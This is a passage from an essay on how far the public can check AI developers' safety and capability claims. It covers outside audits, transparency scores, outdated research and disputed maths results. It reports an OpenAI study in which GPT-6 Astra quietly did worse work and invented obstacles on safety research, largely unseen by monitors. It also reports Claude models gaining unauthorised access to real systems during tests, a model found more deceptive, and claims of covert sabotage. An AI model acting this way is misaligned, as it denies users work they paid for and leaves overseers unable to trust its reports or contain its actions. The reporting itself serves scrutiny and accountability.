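In May 2026, METR (2026) reached a similar verdict on an earlier report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on that evidence alone. Other tests, including its own, persuaded it that the model wasn't capable enough to pose a higher risk.

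METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) disagrees more sharply, this time about a threshold. It accepts that the catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The disagreement shows that two informed groups can differ over whether the same evidence meets a threshold, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong, because METR called a crossing only plausible.

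Readers can't easily check a developer's safety claims themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. That is a plausible reason, given the subject, but it leaves readers having to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

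In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra draws on her experience of METR's investigations to argue for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She thinks companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to "cleanly" verify or disprove. If she is right, hiring more auditors won't help much until companies make claims specific enough to test.

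### Bad news from the companies themselves

Companies sometimes publish and act on results that hurt them. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain, the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

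OpenAI's decision to shelve a model is good evidence that its safety tests aren't only for show. If the company had wanted only reassuring results, it could have redesigned the tests or ignored them. The delay was short, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but the company couldn't have been sure of that when it shelved the earlier model.

In November, OpenAI also reported a fault in a model it was already selling. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) says staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some kinds of safety research. To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks and changed the stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10% when it was to make AI safer. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

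The drop in the quality of Astra's work was associated with ethical doubts in its reasoning, such as doubts about teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought Astra would arguably have been right to openly refuse many of the tasks involved. The fault was that it did worse work without telling anyone.

The finding also undermines OpenAI's claim in September that Astra was the world's most aligned model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model that Astra replaced, showed essentially no gap on the same comparison, so Astra was less aligned on this measure. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the result, but customers who relied on the September claim learned about the problem two months late.

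Anthropic has made similar admissions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic disclosed three of the cases in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. This disclosure was honest but incomplete. Anthropic found the fourth case in August because it was preparing material to share with METR, an outside organization. The case was in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

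### Claude's limits on AI research

In November 2026 some developers accused Anthropic of a more direct deception: secretly making Claude worse at research that could help its competitors. The charge was plausible because Anthropic had done something similar in June.

Anthropic said in Claude Fable 5's system card, dated June 9, 2026, that it had limited the model's help with developing leading language models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks*, the company could change the user's prompt, alter the model's internal activity or make small adjustments to its parameters. It didn't tell users when it did so. Anthropic estimated that the limits affected 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

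Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a long system card, but a researcher who received a deliberately weakened answer could not tell. Under the FTC's test for deception, that disclosure might not have been enough, because reasonable customers may never read a system card. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, Engadget, 2026) reported that researchers objected and Anthropic reversed the policy within two days.

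The dispute returned on November 24, when Pietro Schirano, a former Anthropic employee who runs the company MagicPath, wrote that Claude models would "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of research. The post passed 2.5 million views, and other developers added their own reports. *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research* (Faisal, 2026) describes one that compared Claude's learning curve after 24,000 steps of a training run with that of Google's Gemini Neon after 4,000. A single comparison like this can't show whether the cause was sabotage or an ordinary mistake.

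Some of the confusion came from old documents. People circulated a passage about hidden interventions and attributed it to Anthropic's system cards. Faisal calls the passage unverified, but it matches the June card. In late November, EconoTimes described the June limits as if they were still in force. According to Levytam's *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (2026), Anthropic told reporters that it had removed the hidden safeguards in June. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers' AI projects* (2026) also reports Anthropic's denial and its admission that it had once hidden the limits.

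Anthropic was still limiting some of Claude's skills in November. In its documents for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Faisal quotes, the company says it "took steps to limit advances" in skills that could most directly speed up AI development, including designing language models and making them run faster on specialised chips. Anthropic says the new models perform at about the level of Claude Opus 5.5 in these areas, and that it openly passes some requests to an older model.

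These statements answer the accusation that Anthropic hid the existence of limits, but a user may still not notice when one applies. The system card for Opus 5.5 says that its blocking safeguards "do not covertly change model responses", but a limit built in during training doesn't block anything. It makes the model do worse work than it otherwise could, and the user may think that work is the model's best. This limit is easier to defend than the June policy, because every product has limits and Anthropic has published this one, but it still matters to someone paying for AI research.

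Anthropic denies that it trained Claude to sabotage work, but Claude may sometimes do so anyway. Anthropic attributes some of the reports to the model being overcautious. OpenAI's experiment with Astra suggests a test. Researchers could give Claude matched tasks, describe some as AI research and others as ordinary programming, and compare the results. They would also need to record the responses from Anthropic's servers, which can show whether a request triggered a disclosed refusal. According to Faisal, neither side had published those records. For now, there is good evidence of hidden limits in June but only anecdotal evidence of hidden sabotage in November.

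### Laws and outside audits

Companies that make false safety claims now face specific legal risks as well as the general rules on advertising. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

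Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger the public, but must explain what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

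SB 53 excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer above the law's $500 million revenue threshold. The law also targets false statements more than weak evidence. Anthropic's "low" rating would be hard to challenge as false, since METR agreed with it, although the attorney general might argue that deleting important evidence made the public report misleading. SB 53 doesn't cover claims about ordinary harms, such as how often a model gives bad medical advice.

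The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, explaining why its risks are acceptable, and in many cases to involve independent evaluators. The public may see only a summary. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving the European Commission misleading information. For a large company, the maximum fine is much higher than California's.

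Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

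How much an auditor can reveal depends on its contract. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic divides its evaluators into three groups. The most restricted group sees only what Anthropic chooses to share and needs its approval to publish. A middle group gets more information and can publish without approval. At the highest level, six METR staff members have had roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team since October 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment argument under older terms, without this access.

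Anthropic can no longer stop the six from publishing, but it can still remove certain kinds of information, such as confidential intellectual property. It makes the final decision on what qualifies. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the deletions were justified. That would alert readers to an important omission, though they still wouldn't know what Anthropic had removed.

Payment is another difficulty. Anthropic says that an independent evaluator should own no shares in the company it evaluates and shouldn't depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic directly pays the consulting firm Accenture for evaluation work, because the pooled or government funds it would prefer don't exist. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one client, but it still has a reason to keep Anthropic satisfied. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, but they have long-established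 accounting standards to apply.

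## What release documents leave out

California's law and Anthropic's outside evaluators mostly address catastrophes that haven't happened. Critics such as Bender and Gebru worry at least as much about harms people already face, and complain that release documents hardly mention them. In launch posts, companies rarely explain where the training data came from, what they paid the people who labelled it, how much electricity and water training used, or whether the model works worse for some groups. They also rarely report how the previous model affected its users.

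An omission can mislead as much as a false statement if it leads readers to assume something untrue. Suppose a company's release post says that its new model supports 40 languages, but leaves out that it makes four times as many mistakes in Amharic as in English. An Ethiopian clinic that bought the model would reasonably expect it to work well in Amharic, so the omission is probably deceptive under the FTC's test. Critics also object when a post doesn't mention the model's electricity use, but that omission doesn't fit the FTC's idea of deception because it doesn't give readers a false belief.

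### Scores for 186 releases

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, measured how common these gaps are. (Some of the same researchers later found that most published benchmark results lack basic settings.) They collected what developers had published with 186 models, the latest from the third quarter of 2025, and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely the work of outsiders. They scored each release on seven subjects:

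- 0 if the developer reported no evaluation
- 1 for a vague mention, such as "we check for bias"
- 2 for a concrete result with little about the method
- 3 for enough detail to understand the test and put its result in context

For energy and money, a release could also score 1 by giving technical details, such as chip type and running time, that would let an outsider estimate the energy used or money spent. The averages below are calculated from the study's quarterly results.

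| Subject | Releases that reported nothing | Average score | Average among those that reported something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 0.91 | 1.8 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 0.72 | 2.0 |
| Energy and emissions | 59% | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.28 | 1.6 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 0.54 | 1.2 |
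| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0.12 | 1.5 |

Only 15 of the 186 releases mentioned the people who label data or moderate content. About two-thirds had no information on whether the model works equally well for different groups, although Mitchell and Gebru had proposed model cards partly to report this. Across all seven subjects, Google averaged 1.30, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, while xAI scored zero on all seven. Several of the researchers had worked on models or evaluations in the sample, but there is no obvious favouritism. Hugging Face, where one of the study's leaders works, scored 0.43.

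In the study's headline comparison, developers averaged 0.77, counting their later reports, and outsiders averaged 2.64. The comparison favors outsiders, because the researchers found outside studies by searching for each subject and kept mostly peer-reviewed ones, so only developers got a zero for ignoring a subject. Releases that reported something averaged about 1.7, which halves the gap. Like the STREAM checklist, the scores measure the reporting and not the quality of the tests.

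Outsiders can't fill every gap. Anyone with access to a model can test it for stereotypes, but only the developer and its contractors know what the labellers earned. The researchers recorded 101 outside evaluations of how Anthropic's models handle sensitive content, but none of how much energy the models use. They found no outside evaluations of labour for any developer.

### Energy disappears from the reports

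The average score for reporting on energy and emissions fell from 1.7 for models released in 2022 to about 0.6 in 2023 and 2024, and to 0.2 in the first three quarters of 2025. Part of the fall could come from a change in who was releasing models, since academic and nonprofit developers report more about energy than companies do.

The study also describes reporting on bias as declining, but the evidence for this is weaker. The average fell from about 0.9 in 2022 and 2023 to just under 0.6 afterwards, then rose to 1.09 in the last quarter, the highest since early 2023. That quarter had only 11 models, so the rise may be due to chance. Comparing releases from the same company avoids the problem of a changing mix of companies, and some of these comparisons do show a decline. Meta reported detailed bias tests for its early OPT and Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely in its latest release.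 The researchers saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

They then interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models, five of them at companies, about why so much was missing. One company employee said of bias that "it's something we downplay" because of the political climate. The same person said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said that companies don't want to look bad over the environment, "so they just don't report anything." One academic said that sensitive content gets more attention because corporate customers fear being embarrassed by a toxic chatbot.

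Other explanations were more innocent. Interviewees said that good tests don't exist for many of these subjects and that nonprofits lack the staff to run tests. Some firms that rent out computing power won't say where their data centres are, which makes it hard for a developer to work out the environmental impact.

The admissions deserve some weight because they embarrass the speakers' own industry. But the researchers recruited people through their own contacts, and their interview guide called for showing charts of the reporting trends before asking for explanations. Ten interviews conducted this way can show that some companies keep quiet to protect their image, but not how many do.

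### A hundred yes-or-no questions

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose about their flagship models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 100 questions about each of 13 companies and gave one point for each adequate disclosure. Of the 100 questions, 34 concern what went into the model (including data, labour and computing power), 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release.

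Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then object or add information, and their responses raised the average score by almost ten points.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
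| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | 26 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | 14 |

A company can earn a point without disclosing a fact about its model. If it doesn't know its energy use, for example, it can earn the point by admitting this and naming the cloud provider that does know. This rule sensibly rewards candour, but it means that IBM's 95 points may not represent 95 disclosed facts.

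The companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. They earned 15% of the points available in that category on average. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact.

Meta was one of the exceptions, but a published figure can mislead too. Meta estimated that training Llama 4 caused 1,999 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions, about as much as a year's electricity for 268 American homes. It put its "market-based" emissions at zero because it had matched its electricity use with clean energy. Meta published both numbers and explained the difference, but someone who saw only the zero would badly misunderstand the emissions from training.

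Some companies publish the energy cost of an average answer instead, but readers can't work out total energy use from that without the number of answers. If one answer took 0.3 watt-hours, a billion answers a day would use as much electricity as roughly 10,000 American homes. No company in the index gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Anthropic disclosed more than most about what people use its models for, and published an analysis of a million conversations.

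### How much of the fall was real

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated, but they also rewrote the test between those years. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones, and nine stayed the same. They deliberately made some questions harder. For example, a company could once earn a point for loosely describing what its model could do, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

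The set of companies scored also changed. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, while the five that dropped out had averaged about 63 the year before. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from 55 to 49, so the change of companies accounts for almost two-thirds of the 17-point drop. Among those nine, IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while the other seven fell by an average of 15.

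Mistral's 37-point fall is the largest, and it has at least two other possible causes. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and companies that write their own tend to score higher because they can disclose information outsiders can't find. The index also switched from an open-weight Mistral model to a closed one.

The nine unchanged questions allow a fairer comparison, and some companies answered them less fully. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, and AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens. Neither disclosed this information in 2025. Meta still named the type of chip it had used but no longer gave the number. Wan and colleagues offer these as examples and don't count how often answers got worse. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency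 Index* (2025), 74% of those contacted in 2024 submitted reports, compared with 30% in 2025. Some companies clearly disclosed less, but 17 points is a poor estimate of how much less.

The December 2025 edition is still the latest. The closest thing to an update is the *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition that includes AI companies. It covers 13 developers and focuses on what happens after release, such as how people use the models and whether developers report incidents. Its two researchers reviewed more than 150 documents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). They found that public disclosure has improved unevenly, while developers increasingly share information privately, for example in risk reports to the EU's AI Office.

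### Open weights, closed records

The five companies in the index with open-weight flagship models averaged 50, compared with 35 for the eight with closed ones. But the open-weight companies were split between IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged about 81, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which averaged about 30, below the closed companies' average. Writer came second in the index without releasing its model's weights. Whether a company releases its model's weights is therefore a poor guide to whether it will disclose what went into the model.

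In August 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. Mozilla chose the 16, so the finding doesn't cover every open model. The report also praises a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

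### The companies' reasons

For 27 of the 100 questions, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google was more specific. It said that competitors could work out its methods from the amount of computing it had used, the model's size and architecture, and a summary of its data.

This is a serious argument for keeping some technical details secret. IBM and Writer disclosed their computing and costs anyway, but their secrets are probably worth less. IBM put the total cost of its Granite model at $10 million, and a rival would gain far more from the technical details of a leading model. Google's argument is also mainly against publishing several facts together. It is weaker against a more modest request. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) asks companies to publish only the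 amount of computing used to train each model, and points out that Sam Altman has promised OpenAI will be "extremely transparent". Trade secrecy also hardly explains why companies don't disclose information about bias or labellers' wages, which wouldn't help anyone build a competing model.

Legal risk better explains the secrecy about data. Copyright holders have sued several developers, and Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. The secrecy is understandable, but it doesn't help a writer who wants to know whether a developer used her books.

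Google also argues that details of its training data could help attackers poison that data by planting harmful material for a model to learn from. Some details may well be dangerous to publish. But eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their models' weights from theft, so it is possible to give a general account of a sensitive subject. Carbon emissions have little to do with security, and Google's stated reason for not disclosing them is that there is no standard way to measure them. It could publish a figure and explain its method.

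Finally, a developer may have run a test without reporting it. Reuel and colleagues found that OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing it, and that environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large also came out late. These later reports tended to be more thorough than the ones at launch, but by then many customers had already chosen a model. Developers could easily make clear when they had not run an evaluation, but none did so outright in the 186 releases.

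### When silence is evidence

A company's silence about a result suggests the result is bad only if companies with bad results stay silent more often than companies with good ones. As an invented example, suppose good and bad results are equally common and 90% of companies with bad results say nothing. If only 20% of companies with good results also say nothing, a silent company has about an 82% chance of having a bad result. If 80% of companies with good results say nothing, the chance is about 53%, barely above the 50% chance for any company.

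Labour is probably close to the second case. Because 92% of releases leave it out, one more omission gives little reason to think that the company treats its workers worse than the others do. It is still fair to criticise the whole industry for the omission, since outsiders have no other way to get the information.

Leaving out energy use looks more suspicious. Developers used to report it, and Meta still does, so a large company can. One interviewee said developers stopped because they feared looking bad. A company that rents its computers may not know the figures, but Google doesn't have that excuse because it trains its models on its own machines.

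A company may stop publishing something for reasons other than hiding bad news, though. OpenAI had no obvious reason to conceal the name of a supplier it had disclosed a year earlier, and a general habit of saying less seems likelier. Secrecy about training data suggests that a company expects disclosure to harm it, but disclosing even lawful data can attract lawsuits and help competitors.

Critics also need to show that a company has been silent. George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) reports that "responsible AI" concepts make up 0.004% of the words, or four in 100,000, in technical documents from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. But a document could describe a careful test for racial bias without using any of the words on the researchers' list.

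For bias, at least, readers can consult outside evaluations when a developer reports nothing. Outsiders can test any model they can use, and Reuel and colleagues recorded 29 outside evaluations of bias in Anthropic's models and 27 in Google's.

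## Where critics have understated what models can do

When developers report nothing, readers often turn to academic research, but they need to know which model the researchers tested and when. Many papers omit this, and many also draw conclusions about "AI" in general from models that newer ones had already outperformed. Critics who demand evidence from companies should meet the same standard by naming the model, giving the date and describing the test.

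### Papers about overtaken models

In *Frontier Lag* (2026), Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far academic papers trail the technology. They searched a research database for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and got 112,303 results. Of these, 18,574 tested at least one named model on an applied task in a field such as medicine, law or coding. An AI system extracted the details from titles and abstracts, and the two researchers independently coded a sample to check it.

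One study of papers that test AI models ranked the models with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and puts GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, the study compared the best model tested with the best model available to the public at the time. In the median paper, the best model tested scored 10.45 points lower. The best available model gained about 12.5 points a year over most of this period, so the median paper was about ten months out of date when the tests were run, and readers saw the results later still.

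The ten-month figure is uncertain because only 18% of the papers with readable full text give the date of their tests. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead lowers the median gap to 3.8 points. Among the 746 papers that give a usable date, the median gap is 3.5 points, or a little over three months. Researchers who record dates may take more care to test recent models, so three months may be too low for the rest.

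Vague model names add to the uncertainty. In 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025, the audit lists the best model tested as GPT-3.5 or older, but only 174 of those papers name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others use only the name "ChatGPT", which the audit counts as GPT-3.5 even though ChatGPT had switched to better models by then. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead guessed the version from the date, the median gap fell to 9.0 points. They found a gap under every assumption they tried, and it has been widening by about four points a year.

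They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% confidence interval 47% to 58%) state their conclusions about AI as a class instead of the particular models tested. The AI system flagged only about 42%, but it missed about a quarter of these generalisations when compared with human coding, so the researchers corrected the figure upwards. The two coders sometimes disagreed, and the estimate would be 50% using one coder's judgements alone and 59% using the other's.

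Some of these generalisations may be justified. A paper that tests ten leading models from five companies has good grounds for a conclusion about current AI, and a paper that tests one cheap model doesn't, but the audit counts them the same way. The worst papers combine an old model, a weak or poorly described test setup, and a general conclusion with no human comparison. They make up 8.9% of the papers in medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning that the researchers could classify.

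In the audit, papers with negative conclusions tested models about as close to the best available as papers with positive conclusions did. This doesn't support the suspicion that sceptical academics choose weak models to get the failures they want. Gringras and Salahshoor use the word "misrepresentation" in their title but say they don't mean to accuse anyone of bad faith. Other possible reasons for the use of old models are that they may be cheaper and that peer review is slow.

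### How old results make new claims look like hype

Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study of GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, tested without reasoning or web search. The study's abstract says that language models "fail at clinical diagnosis", and a newspaper reports that AI fails at clinical diagnosis. If a reader then sees a launch post announcing a record score on a medical test, she may reasonably conclude that the company is exaggerating. Both results could be correct, however, because they concern different models.

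The researchers only sketch this chain of events and didn't trace a real example or measure what readers believe. They also didn't repeat the tests with better models, so they can't say how many of the conclusions would change. "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth," they write. Outdated papers can also make AI look better than it is. For example, an abstract might say that "AI shows promise in tutoring," and a school might then buy a worse product than the one in the study.

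Some writers distrust AI companies' claims as a rule. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, says in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that readers should "almost entirely discount any claims made by the AI companies themselves" until outsiders verify them. But he was less strict with evidence against such claims. He cited several reports that small, cheap models could find the same software flaws as Claude Mythos. A reader pointed out in the comments that two of these reports described the same experiment, by the security company Aisle. Aisle had shown the models the faulty code, often with a hint, and had itself described the results as an upper bound on what the models could do unaided.

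### Forecasts and results

Todd compared forecasts about AI with what had happened by October 2026, and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic while most others had expected too little. Many of the forecasts came from a panel of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most.

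| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
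| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd included his own mistakes. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major mathematical problem by December 2027, and he thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

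These misses aren't independent evidence. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Anyone who assumed it wouldn't was likely to underestimate several of these measures at once. The review shows that people badly misjudged the speed of progress, but it doesn't show that they will do so again.

The review is also weak evidence of whether release claims are accurate, because a forecast concerns future models and a release claim usually concerns the one on sale. It is more relevant to the promises about later models that Bender calls "citations to the future". Todd's evidence suggests that many of those promises came true, but late. He says readers would have done well to assume that whatever company leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. That is a good record for a forecaster, but much less good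 for a customer who bought a product for what it would do in six months and waited 18.

The leaders do worse under a stricter marking scheme. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions, five of which had been settled by mid-August. The only one that came true was that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than most, and counts predictions that come true late as misses. Five cases are also too few to show how reliable anyone is in general.

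### Ten problems that somebody had already solved

Nobody has to wait years to check a claim about mathematics, and outsiders caught a false one by OpenAI within days.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left many difficult problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which are still open. In October 2025, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

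Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper with a solution (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found such papers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the claim embarrassing, Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

Weil's phrase "previously unsolved" was false, though Sellke's "listed as open" was accurate. The word "found" blurred the difference, since it can mean either working out a solution or looking one up. The Decoder notes that Bubeck, one of the OpenAI researchers, used the phrase "found solutions" although he knew what GPT-5 had contributed. This was clearly a misleading claim about a model's abilities, and the critics were right about it.

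Some critics then made exaggerated claims of their own. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". By Bloom's account, the model had found references to other people's work, so it was Weil who presented the solutions as new. Olson also took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". An executive's careless post is good evidence about how a company checks its publicity, but we can learn almost nothing from it about what the next model will do.

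Bloom concluded that GPT-5's ability to search the literature was already impressive and didn't need exaggerating. The mathematician Terence Tao also thought at the time that AI's most immediate use in mathematics was for tedious jobs like literature searches, not for the hardest open problems.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

Eleven months later, an OpenAI model solved one of those hardest problems, which had been open for roughly 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a flow can break down in a finite time by developing a singularity, where the fluid's speed becomes infinite. The proof covers fluids under a smooth outside force, as Live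 Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

OpenAI used an unreleased model and about 10,000 AI agents to find the proof, which took 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language for proofs, and verifying it. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. People still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the intended one, but they can do so by reading the definitions and the statement, without following the proof. OpenAI published the Lean files, so anyone can run the check.

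Outsiders had to find out whether the solutions to the Erdős problems were new, but nobody had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem before, and the theorem is proved. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result as a solution on the day of the announcement but noted that it was controversial.

The controversy is about credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, extensively, and had a breakthrough on August 15. OpenAI says it started its own project on September 1, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. In an account quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster says he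 then asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on his Codex sessions, which contained all the drafts for the project. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, and he says he got no answer when he asked again about training.

*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies its proof drew on the pair's work. According to Live Science, the company also says that what Buckmaster typed into Codex in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

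Lean can't settle this dispute, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not who thought of it. Readers can accept the theorem without trusting OpenAI, but they have to trust the company's claim that its model found the proof independently. The problem resembles benchmark contamination, and an outside auditor with access to the training data and the agents' records could look for Buckmaster's drafts. Even if his suspicion were correct, OpenAI's system would have produced a complete proof and a formal version of it within five days.

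On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that a flow can break down without any outside force, which Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). They also relied heavily on AI, and their proof also has a computer-checkable version. The two sides disagree about who deserves credit for the September result, but both have shown that AI can contribute to mathematics at this level. Todd writes that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

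### Critics' predictions

Gary Marcus, who dismissed Anthropic's warning about Mythos as theatre, makes unusually specific predictions that are easy to check. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast rapid AI progress in mathematics. Marcus called this "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Fourteen months later OpenAI had its Navier–Stokes proof, so Marcus was wrong.

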